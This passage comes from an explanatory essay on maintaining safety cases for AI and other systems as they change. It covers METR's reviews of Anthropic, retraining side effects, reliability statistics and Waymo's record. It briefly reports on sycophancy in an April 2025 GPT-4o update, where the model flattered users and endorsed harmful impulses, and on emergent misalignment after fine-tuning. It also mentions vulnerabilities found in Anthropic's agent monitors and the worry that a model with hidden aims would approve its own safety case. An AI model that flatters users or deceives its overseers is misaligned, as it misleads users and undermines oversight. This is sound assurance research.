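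That public evidence would not convince a sceptic on its own. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

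METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR said readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. Readers of company accounts don't see the auditor's working papers either, but in many countries a regulator can inspect those papers and punish a careless auditor. Nobody has that role for METR's reviews. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

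### Terms of access

METR worked under three different sets of terms that autumn. For its September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR had ten working days to run its own tests. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or delete any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

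Readers got the full October review, though its terms look worst because a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish may soften a criticism without being asked. The October reviewers could criticise the argument but could not audit the evidence. The November reviewers saw far more but could show readers less of it. METR could do much more of the audit in November, though it still depended on records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

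An auditor can also test monitoring directly to learn how it fails under attack, which a written claim that it works can't show. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

"Independent review" can mean anything from two weeks with a questionnaire to months inside the company, so Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a common scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). An audit at the lowest level examines a particular system over a limited time. At the highest level, auditors continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The paper treats the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced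 developers.

Like reasonable and limited assurance, these levels grade the audit, not the model. A dangerous model could receive a top-level audit, and ideally the auditor would report the danger. The scale makes explicit how far the auditor has to trust the company, which the accountants' terms leave vague. METR's autumn assessment was unusually deep, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have withheld a dataset. There is no sign that Anthropic did, and METR reported getting more access than it expected. But the assessment wasn't designed to catch a dishonest company, so it belongs well below the top of this scale.

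### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a case properly takes a lot of reading. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages that refers to nearly 400 other documents. To test whether language models could do some of the work, they turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four models review GSN cases from health care, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

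The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The scoring is a bigger limitation, because it measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. An auditor would want to know what share of the serious faults a model finds and how many false alarms it raises. A direct test would plant known faults in sound arguments and count how many the model caught.

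Auditors will also meet assurance cases written by language models. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) describes a neural network that takes diagrams as input and was trained to tell these cases from human-written ones. It scored about 0.94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of the target cases it finds. The collection contains 217 model-written cases and only 46 human-written ones, so if the score is for spotting model-written cases, a program that labelled every case model-written would get about 0.90. The network may also have partly learned to recognise how GPT-4o draws arrows, because the original model-written cases lacked arrows and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them.

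Ikhwantri and Marijan also had the network predict which boxes an arrow should join. On human-written cases, it would rank a real arrow above a false one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tool like this could help a reviewer find arrows worth checking again. But it learns which boxes authors usually connect, and a bad argument can connect its boxes in the usual way. The researchers present both results as aids to analysis, not as measures of a case's quality.

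The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is about Claude models. Claude may well find errors that tired people miss, and anyone can check the errors it reports. Its approval is much less useful, because if a Claude model had hidden aims, it would have a strong reason to approve an argument that it had none.

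## What does a change after release do to the argument?

An assurance case describes a system at one point in time. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* says that the case will almost inevitably need revising even if nobody changes the system, because engineers write it before the system goes into use and have to predict how the system and its operators will behave. People also change machine-learning systems often, and in several ways. The table shows which part of the argument each kind of change puts in doubt first, using the hospital's X-ray model and the bank's customer-service assistant as examples.

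| Change | Example | What it puts in doubt first |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer trains the X-ray model on more images and releases version 1.1. | Evidence: the test report is about version 1.0. |
| New instructions | The bank tells its assistant to be friendlier. | Evidence: the testers used the old instructions. |
| Altered filters | The bank loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless questions. | A step: the argument relied on the filter to catch the model's mistakes. |
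| New tools or data sources | The assistant can now cancel standing orders. | A step: the list of hazards no longer covers everything the assistant can do. |
| New users | The bank opens the assistant to teenagers. | Context: the case was about adult customers. |
| A shift in the inputs | The hospital starts to see older and sicker patients. | An assumption: the test images may no longer resemble those in use. |

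Most changes affect more than one box. For example, once the assistant can cancel standing orders, the old test conversations are out of date too. A shift in the inputs is the easiest change to miss, because it happens without a decision by the hospital or a notice from a supplier.

### Tracing the damage

Kelly and McDermid's procedure for dealing with such changes begins with someone recognising that a change matters, which can be difficult even in a simple system. They describe a buzzer that sounds in British train cabs when a train passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers take notice of it. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, which would make the assumption false even though every part of the train still works as designed.

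Next, engineers put a cross over the box in the GSN diagram that the change affects and trace the effects from there. If the box is a test report, the claims that rely on it are now in doubt, as are the claims above those, up to the top of the diagram. If it is a context box, the doubt also spreads downwards, because everything beneath the box inherits the context.

These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They mark the boxes that the change might affect, and an engineer then has to decide which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason whenever the engineer judges a box unaffected, since one wrong judgment of this kind can hide the rest of the damage.

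Engineers can repair the argument by weakening a claim, narrowing the context or finding new evidence. They start from the highest damaged claim and work down to the evidence. Then they check whether the repair has damaged anything else, and repeat the process if it has.

In Kelly and McDermid's main example, the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor has to respond within 5 seconds. A computer analysis of the code puts the slowest possible response at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests is 2.4 seconds. The engineers later discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds, with plenty of time to spare, but the analysis no longer does. The engineers could therefore accept a weaker argument, at least for a while, though rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably best. If the new result is 2.9 seconds, they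 have to restate the claim about the analysis, but not the 5-second claim. Kelly and McDermid compare this kind of margin to a car's "crumple zone".

They consider software essential for tracing changes through any non-trivial argument, but leave the judgement to the engineer. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, automate more of the work. They attach searchable tags to the argument and turn each item of evidence into a measurement or a logical formula. A query can then find the evidence that a change has made invalid, but only if someone has entered the change. Their example is the camera-based emergency braking of a driverless factory vehicle.

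### A retrained model

Suppose the developer of the hospital's X-ray model replaces version 1.0 with a retrained version 1.1. The hospital puts one cross over the context box, which names version 1.0, and another over the report of the test on 3,000 urgent images. The context box is attached to the top claim, so the whole diagram is now in question.

The hospital then goes through the boxes. The claim about ranking no longer has evidence to support it. The record of the outage drill is still valid if version 1.1 runs on the same server and the staff have the same plan, and the hospital writes this down. The radiologists' reason for choosing a limit of 1 in 1,000 doesn't depend on the version. But the hospital needs to recheck the assumption that the test images resemble those in use. If the developer used the 3,000 test images for the retraining, they are no longer a fair test.

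The obvious way to repair the argument is to repeat the test, with fresh images if necessary, and then rewrite the top claim, the claim about ranking and the reference to the report. Whether version 1.0's good record should also count in favour of version 1.1 is a statistical question. The hospital has much less safety margin than the reactor. If the new test produced a single error, the hospital would have to test more images, accept a weaker limit or use the model for fewer patients. It could also ask the developer for a more cautious model, but this would put more ordinary images near the top of the queue.

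If nobody follows this procedure, the old diagram either stays valid but describes a model the hospital no longer runs, or contains a false claim. The outcome depends on which of Graydon's readings of a context box the hospital uses. An auditor who reads the box as a label could review the whole argument and find no fault in it, unless the hospital has followed Graydon's advice and made the version it runs a separate subclaim.

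### A new scanner

Suppose the hospital keeps version 1.0 but buys a new scanner. The radiology department may not think of this as a change to the model, so the person who maintains the safety case may never hear of it. If they do, they put one cross over the context box, which refers to the hospital's "present scanners", and another over the assumption about the test images. The test report is still accurate, so it gets no cross, but it no longer covers all the images that the model has to rank.

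(Readers may also disagree about whether "present" means the scanners at the time of writing or those in use today.)

Repeating the test is harder this time, because nobody has any images from the new scanner yet. If it produces five urgent images a day, collecting 3,000 will take 600 days. The hospital can meanwhile narrow the context by sending the new scanner's images to the radiologists without a rank. That creates a new hazard, because a collapsed lung on an unranked image could wait until the end of the day if the radiologists read the ranked images first. The hospital therefore also needs a rule about who reads the unranked images and when.

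Differences between real scanners can greatly affect a system's output. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Christopher Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied a Google system that reads mammograms and recommends which women to recall for further tests. In past cases, it would have recalled 10.9% of the women scanned on a newer machine but 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

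The researchers then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from 2016 to set the threshold above which it recommends a recall. It recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

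The system still separated women with cancer from women without it about as well as before, so the problem was the outdated threshold. If the safety case had made separate claims about the model's accuracy and the threshold, only the threshold claim would have failed.

The researchers noticed the problem quickly because recalls are common. Screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in the London trial, so a rise in the share of cancers the system missed would have taken much longer to show up. The hospital's X-ray model has the same difficulty. Staff will soon notice if it starts to rank too many images high, but its dangerous error, ranking an urgent image low, is rare.

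### Containing a change behind an interface

Reviewing a whole safety case after every change takes a lot of work. The modular safety cases that York developed for aircraft computers are meant to reduce this work. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) describes contracts in which engineers record what the modules must provide to each other at their interfaces. As long as a changed module still meets its contracts, engineers don't have to re-examine the others.

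Kelly illustrates this with two programs, A and B, that share a computer. If engineers rewrite A but it still meets its guarantees, they revise only the module about A. If A now exchanges information with B differently, they also have to revise the module about interactions. If they change how the computer manages its memory, the programs may be able to interfere with each other in new ways, and every module may need revision. Kelly advises engineers to guarantee outcomes, such as that neither program can write to the other's memory, rather than particular ways of achieving them. They can then replace the mechanism without breaking the contract.

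Retraining a model is most like changing the memory management. A developer can't correct how the X-ray model detects collapsed lungs and leave the rest alone, because the same numbers contribute to many of its judgements. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the model may come to use all its other inputs differently. Strict interfaces between parts would limit the effects of a change, but they are hard to enforce because people use machine learning where they can't specify the behaviour they want without data.

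Even an improvement outside the model can do harm. If a supplier corrects an error in an input signal, for example, a model that has learned to allow for that error may give worse results.

### How far the effects of retraining spread

Researchers now measure one part of this problem by counting negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) does this for language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly.

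The share of negative flips also depends on the instructions given to the model. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5, the share was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A hospital or bank that tested a new model with somebody else's instructions could therefore badly underestimate the share it would see with its own. *RAGFlip* (2026) similarly counts the queries whose results get worse when a new program for fetching documents replaces the old one.

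If testers knew in advance which answers would flip, they could concentrate on those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried to predict this for multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions but found no universal signal.

Retraining can also affect behaviour unrelated to the task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how a language model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may start to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. The effect largely disappears if developers present the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't cause it. The paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. This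 is a little like a partition inside the model, but researchers had to know about the side effect before they could block it.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) makes the problem look more manageable. Its models mastered the narrow task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early. But training on harmless tasks can also change a model's behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many fine-tuned versions of two open models were, on average, riskier than the originals in many categories of behaviour. The versions often differed from each other by more than this average shift, so tests of one version are a poor guide to how another will behave.

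OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in deployed products. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose it, and unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI gave the reward only when the personality was switched on, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, mentioned these creatures more than its predecessor. A safety case module would have been wrong if it included the claim that the personality affected only the users who chose it.

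Engineers need not redraw the diagram of the argument after each retraining. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a safety case for the perception systems of self-driving cars, derives its claims from the task rather than from the model. After retraining, engineers recompute or recheck the limits on the model's errors at the bottom of the argument, and the figures higher up follow automatically. This keeps the paperwork small, but the argument controls the risk only if its claims cover every way in which a retrained model could become dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) relies on ordinary engineering procedures for changes to conventional components, but says that engineers will almost certainly need further checks that a changed AI component has no unintended behaviour.

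That is feasible for the X-ray model, which can only rank images. With a general-purpose language model, it is safer to build the interface around the model than to look for one inside it. For instance, if ordinary software prevents the bank's assistant from moving more than £100, retraining the model can't raise that limit.

Conventional software has many of the same problems. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* points out that programs sharing a computer on an aircraft can cause each other to fail. Sculley and colleagues mention Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Suppliers of ordinary software also make changes without telling everyone, and users can change too, as the train drivers show. But engineers have standard tools for finding which parts of a program depend on which, and they can delete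 obsolete code or keep one program out of another's memory. Sculley and colleagues found far fewer tools for tracing which data a model depends on. Even with a complete list of those data, the hospital wouldn't know which images version 1.1 will rank differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

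OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and of more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

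The automated tests before launch, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

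The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An assurance case for the update would have needed a claim such as "The updated model rarely endorses a user's false belief or harmful plan", with a number in place of "rarely". A claim that the new version is no worse than the last would not be enough, because these endorsements could become more common over several updates, and OpenAI had made five major ones in about a year. The evidence would have had to include long conversations with angry or distressed users, some with the memory feature switched on.

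OpenAI could easily have thought of this claim, because its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. In a GSN diagram, the claim would have been a box with nothing beneath it, and a reviewer could have spotted that gap without knowing how the model worked.

A diagram would also have shown what the user trial could and couldn't support. The update trained the model partly to win users' approval, and the trial then measured that approval. A sycophantic model would probably do well in such a trial, so the result didn't resolve the testers' doubt. Still, someone at OpenAI would have had to treat that vague doubt as a defeater that needed an answer. A company in a hurry can dismiss a defeater in a diagram as easily as a tester's remark.

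OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches, block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small, so an outside auditor would have had little reason to look for a change that week.

OpenAI knew the restored version well, but people were using it differently than they had a year earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that many more people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. Any argument written for the old version's original users would have needed a new context box, even though the model was the same.

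## How much of the old version's evidence counts for the new one?

The hospital has replaced version 1.0 of its X-ray model with version 1.1 and would like to use the old version's good record as evidence for the new one. The value of that record depends on how much evidence version 1.1 would need without it.

Suppose a model gives a low rank to a fraction *p* of urgent images, and each image is an independent trial. The chance that it makes no mistake on *n* urgent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* reaches about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. If the error rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* images would therefore be at most about 5%. After *n* images without a mistake, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

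The clean test on 3,000 urgent images therefore supports a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the hospital sees 50 urgent images a day and checks the outcome of every one, live use takes 60 days to provide as much evidence. But if the developer updates the model every month, the count restarts with each version, and each version handles only about 1,500 urgent images. A month without mistakes then supports a limit of just 2 in 1,000, and a single mistake would raise that limit to about 3 in 1,000.

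### What the 3/*n* bound takes for granted

The trials have to be independent. Three images of the same patient, taken an hour apart, share whatever makes that patient hard to read. If the month's 1,500 images came in threes like this, they might count as only 500 trials, and the bound would be 6 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an assessor who doubts independence can even lose confidence as tests without failures accumulate, because a bad system whose results tend to repeat can also produce a long series of them.

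The inputs have to stay the same too. A clean summer says little about a winter full of pneumonia.

The bound also assumes that staff notice every failure. If they catch only half of the model's mistakes, a clean record limits only the half they would have caught, so the true bound is twice as high. At the hospital, a radiologist who can see that the model put an image at the bottom of the queue may look at it less carefully and miss the same problem, and both mistakes then go into the record as an agreement. The radiologists who check outcomes should therefore not see the ranks.

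The record also has to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can override the car's plan, for instance by braking. The monitor can fail by not stepping in when it should, or by stepping in for no reason. If the log records both simply as "failure", even a statistical method designed to be cautious can give dangerously optimistic answers. Their results apply only between significant updates, and they count further training as a significant update.

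### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, the standard that defines the safety integrity levels, accepts experience of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Under that rule, version 1.0's record can't be used as evidence for the new version. They find this too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old evidence is therefore still relevant, but less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

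Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, do this with conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Hardly anyone can defend such detailed starting probabilities. With the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then takes the worst result from all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those beliefs.

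Here the assessor needs two beliefs. One is a confidence of 1 − *α* that the old system's probability of failure is at most *p*. The other is a confidence of *c* that the new system's probability of failure is no higher than the old one's. Both are true with a probability of at least *M* = *c* − *α*. Before anyone has tested the new system, the worst case is the same as in the earlier bound for an expert who may be wrong, namely certain failure unless both are true:

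chance of failure ≤ 1 − *M*(1 − *p*)

An assessor who is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, gets a bound of 11%. That's useless for most purposes, but a system that always fails can't pass a single test. After *n* trials without a failure, the worst case is a system that is bad enough to matter but good enough to have got through. If *z* is its failure rate, the bound becomes

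[*M*(1 − *p*)ⁿ*p* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ*z*] / [*M*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + (1 − *M*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

with whichever *z* above *p* makes this largest. The table shows the results for the same old system.

| Clean trials of the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

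The first few trials lower the bound the most, but no number of trials brings it below 0.1%, because the assessor said only that the old system fails at most 0.1% of the time and that the new one is no worse. Both systems might fail exactly that often. To get the bound below 0.1%, the assessor has to say, with evidence, how likely it is that the old system's failure rate was much lower than that.

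Suppose the hospital is 95% sure that version 1.0 meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that version 1.1 is no worse. Its chance of a mistake on the next urgent image is at most 15% before any trials, and at most about 1 in 960 after a clean month of 1,500 images. If it is only 50% sure that version 1.1 is no worse, these figures are 55% and about 1 in 820. The belief in "no worse" therefore matters a great deal on the first day and surprisingly little a month later. (These are averages over everything the hospital is unsure about, so they aren't comparable with the 95% bound of 2 in 1,000.)

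Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, then updating it with the new system's clean trials. This gives an optimistic estimate even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system was poor, the improvement may have made the new one middling. A poor system would probably have failed the trials, so a clean record nearly rules it out, but a middling one is more likely to pass, which keeps the average failure rate higher. In one of their examples, the conservative estimate after 100,000 clean trials is about 1 in 38,000, while this method gives about 1 in 112,000.

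Old evidence doesn't always reduce the testing needed, either. In another example, an assessor who is 90% sure that the new version is "no worse" needs 100,000 clean trials to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. The ordinary formula for a clean record, which uses no evidence from an old system, requires about 40,400 trials to support the same figure with 99% confidence.

### When a better old record lowers confidence

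Salako, Strigini and Zhao imagine a company that has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another, where the company believes conditions are probably no harder. They found that as the car's failure-free miles in the first city increase, the number of miles it must drive in the second city falls at first, then rises without limit.

The company's belief that the car is "probably no worse" in the second city is an average over all the ways the first city might have turned out. If the car does extremely well in the first city, that performance becomes harder to match, and the belief does not rule out that the second city is an exception where the car does worse.

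Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect by asking for a stronger belief. Whatever the old system's true failure rate, the new one has to be no worse with the same probability *φ*. Even an unlimited clean record for the old system then raises confidence in the new one only to *φ*, if nobody has tried the new one yet. After *n* clean trials of the new system, the confidence that it meets a required limit *r* is

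*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*φ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

where *ε* is a stricter target that the developers aim for and have some chance of reaching.

For the hospital, *r* is 1 in 1,000, and *ε* might be 1 in 10,000. If *φ* is 90%, version 1.1 needs about 830 clean images to reach 95% confidence, which takes 17 days instead of 60. If *φ* is 80%, it needs 35 days. If *φ* is 50%, it needs about 65 days, slightly longer than if the hospital ignored version 1.0's evidence. These are best-case figures because they assume an unlimited record for version 1.0, and its actual record was far shorter.

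### How far past safe operation extends

Someone deciding whether to keep a system running may care more about whether anything will go wrong in the next year than about its failure rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) starts from that question. The assessor supplies one belief, the probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap.

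Suppose the system has run for some time without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know about a future period *k* times as long. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period. Then the chance of no mishap in the future period is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*]

and the conservative answer uses whichever *s* makes this smallest. If *P* is 92%, the answer stays at 95% for a future period up to five times as long as the past one. After two clean months with a fixed number of vehicles, a company could be 95% confident about the other ten months of the year. The period then grows as the clean record does.

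A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster because it drives more miles each year. If vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate, a multiplier of *k* in miles becomes √(*k* + 1) − 1 in calendar time. The multiplier of five therefore becomes about 1.45, so one clean year supports roughly another year and a half.

The method suits a simple system that might be faultless, such as the ordinary software that stops the bank's assistant from moving more than £100. It doesn't suit the X-ray model, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. A model that just meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make 1.5 mistakes a month on average, and a single one would destroy all the confidence the method had built up. Bishop and colleagues also allow for a very small failure rate instead of zero, but the predictions then hold only over periods short enough for that rate not to matter.

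They also assume a constant failure rate. They say the method could still work for a system that people keep updating if someone convincingly showed that each update did no harm.

### Is a retrained model probably no worse?

For ordinary software, there are several good reasons to think that a new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues mention bug fixes. Programmers who try to remove a fault succeed more often than they make things worse, so 50% should be a cautious value for *c*. Salako, Strigini and Zhao prefer to estimate *c* by counting how often similar fixes reduced reliability in the past.

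Both reasons are weaker for a retrained model. Research on negative flips showed that retraining changes answers across many different inputs, and a model can improve on average without making fewer of the rare errors that matter. Bishop and colleagues suspect that repairs to machine-learning systems may only make the failure rate rise and fall, with no clear downward trend, though they offer no data.

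A developer could collect evidence from its own updates. Suppose it had released twenty and none had made the dangerous error more common. If each update counts as a trial, then by the same reasoning that gives 3/*n*, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such updates make the error more common. That would support a value of about 86% for "no worse", after nearly two years of monthly releases. But the developer would have to know that all twenty were harmless. A model that misses 1 urgent image in 2,000 makes 0.75 mistakes a month on average, and one that misses 1 in 1,000 makes 1.5. The hospital could easily fail to tell them apart from its monthly records.

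The hospital can do better by keeping the images. In a year, it collects about 18,000 urgent images whose outcomes it knows, and it can run version 1.1 on all of them before the new version ranks a single patient. If version 1.1 made no mistakes, the bound would be about 1.6 in 10,000, without relying on any belief about version 1.0. This works only if the developer has not trained on those images and if next month's patients resemble last year's. The hospital then needs live use only to check that the patients are similar. In this case, the checked images collected while the old version was in use are much more valuable than that version's clean record.

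The hospital could also make "no worse" true by design if it kept version 1.0 running and put near the top of the queue any image that either version puts there. An urgent image would then end up near the bottom only if both versions missed it, so version 1.0 alone would have missed it too. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues consider it quite rare for an extra safety channel like this to reduce safety. The drawback is that more images would be marked for early reading, and if there were too many, urgent ones would again have to wait.

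Everything so far also applies to an unchanged system in a new setting, such as version 1.0 at a second hospital. The belief is then that the new setting is no harder than the old one, and that belief can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4. The unit had a good record on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5's first flight, and the rocket was lost.

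### Waymo's mileage

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and has the longest public record of any such system. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Injury crashes are common enough to count, so Waymo doesn't have to rely on the absence of failures. Such a large difference over so many miles is also unlikely to be due to chance.

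There is much less evidence about deaths. Bishop and colleagues put the American average at about one death per 100 million miles, and cite a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least that safe. (An assessor who began 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than the average would need only 69 million.) Waymo's total mileage is about that large. But the calculation requires that none of those miles involved a death and that one unchanged system drove them all, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. If ten versions had driven 27 million miles each (an invented split) and the latest had no deaths, its miles would show, with the same confidence, only that its rate is at most one death per 9 million miles, roughly ten times the human average.

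On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers holding back traffic. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction incidents and that the cars hit nothing. It also paused freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

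The ban doesn't contradict the 82%, because a count of injury crashes excludes incidents in which no one was hurt, however close they came to killing a road worker. The overall figure can also hide danger on one kind of road. Suppose 2% of the miles were on freeways, human drivers have injury crashes at the same rate per mile on every kind of road, and Waymo's cars had twice that rate on freeways. The overall reduction would still be 82% if the cars had about 86% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers everywhere else. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the cars were that bad on freeways, but the overall figure can't rule it out.

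Koopman and Widen argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test, partly because a fair comparison with human drivers is hard to construct. Total harm can also fall while risk shifts to particular people, such as road workers, and a car that is safer overall can still have an unreasonably dangerous feature.

The construction problem also bears on whether new versions are "probably no worse". The DMV said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and restrictions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state over safety problems. This history doesn't show that any update made the cars worse, but it does show that nobody could assume a fix had worked just because the company had released it. Closures of this kind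 are also too rare for the next few million miles to show whether a fix worked.

The pooled mileage is good evidence about Waymo as a developer. Over many versions, its way of building, testing and releasing software has produced cars that injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the mix of roads where they drove. That is a reason to expect the next version to be good on the same mix. Applying the evidence to a particular version on a particular kind of road requires separate evidence that this version is no worse there than its predecessors were on average. Crash figures broken down by software version and type of road would help, as would a count of construction closures that the cars met and handled correctly. The DMV made roughly the same distinction when it removed freeways from the permit but left Waymo's cars on city streets, where they were still giving more than half a million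 rides a week.

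## Can an argument stay valid while the system keeps changing?

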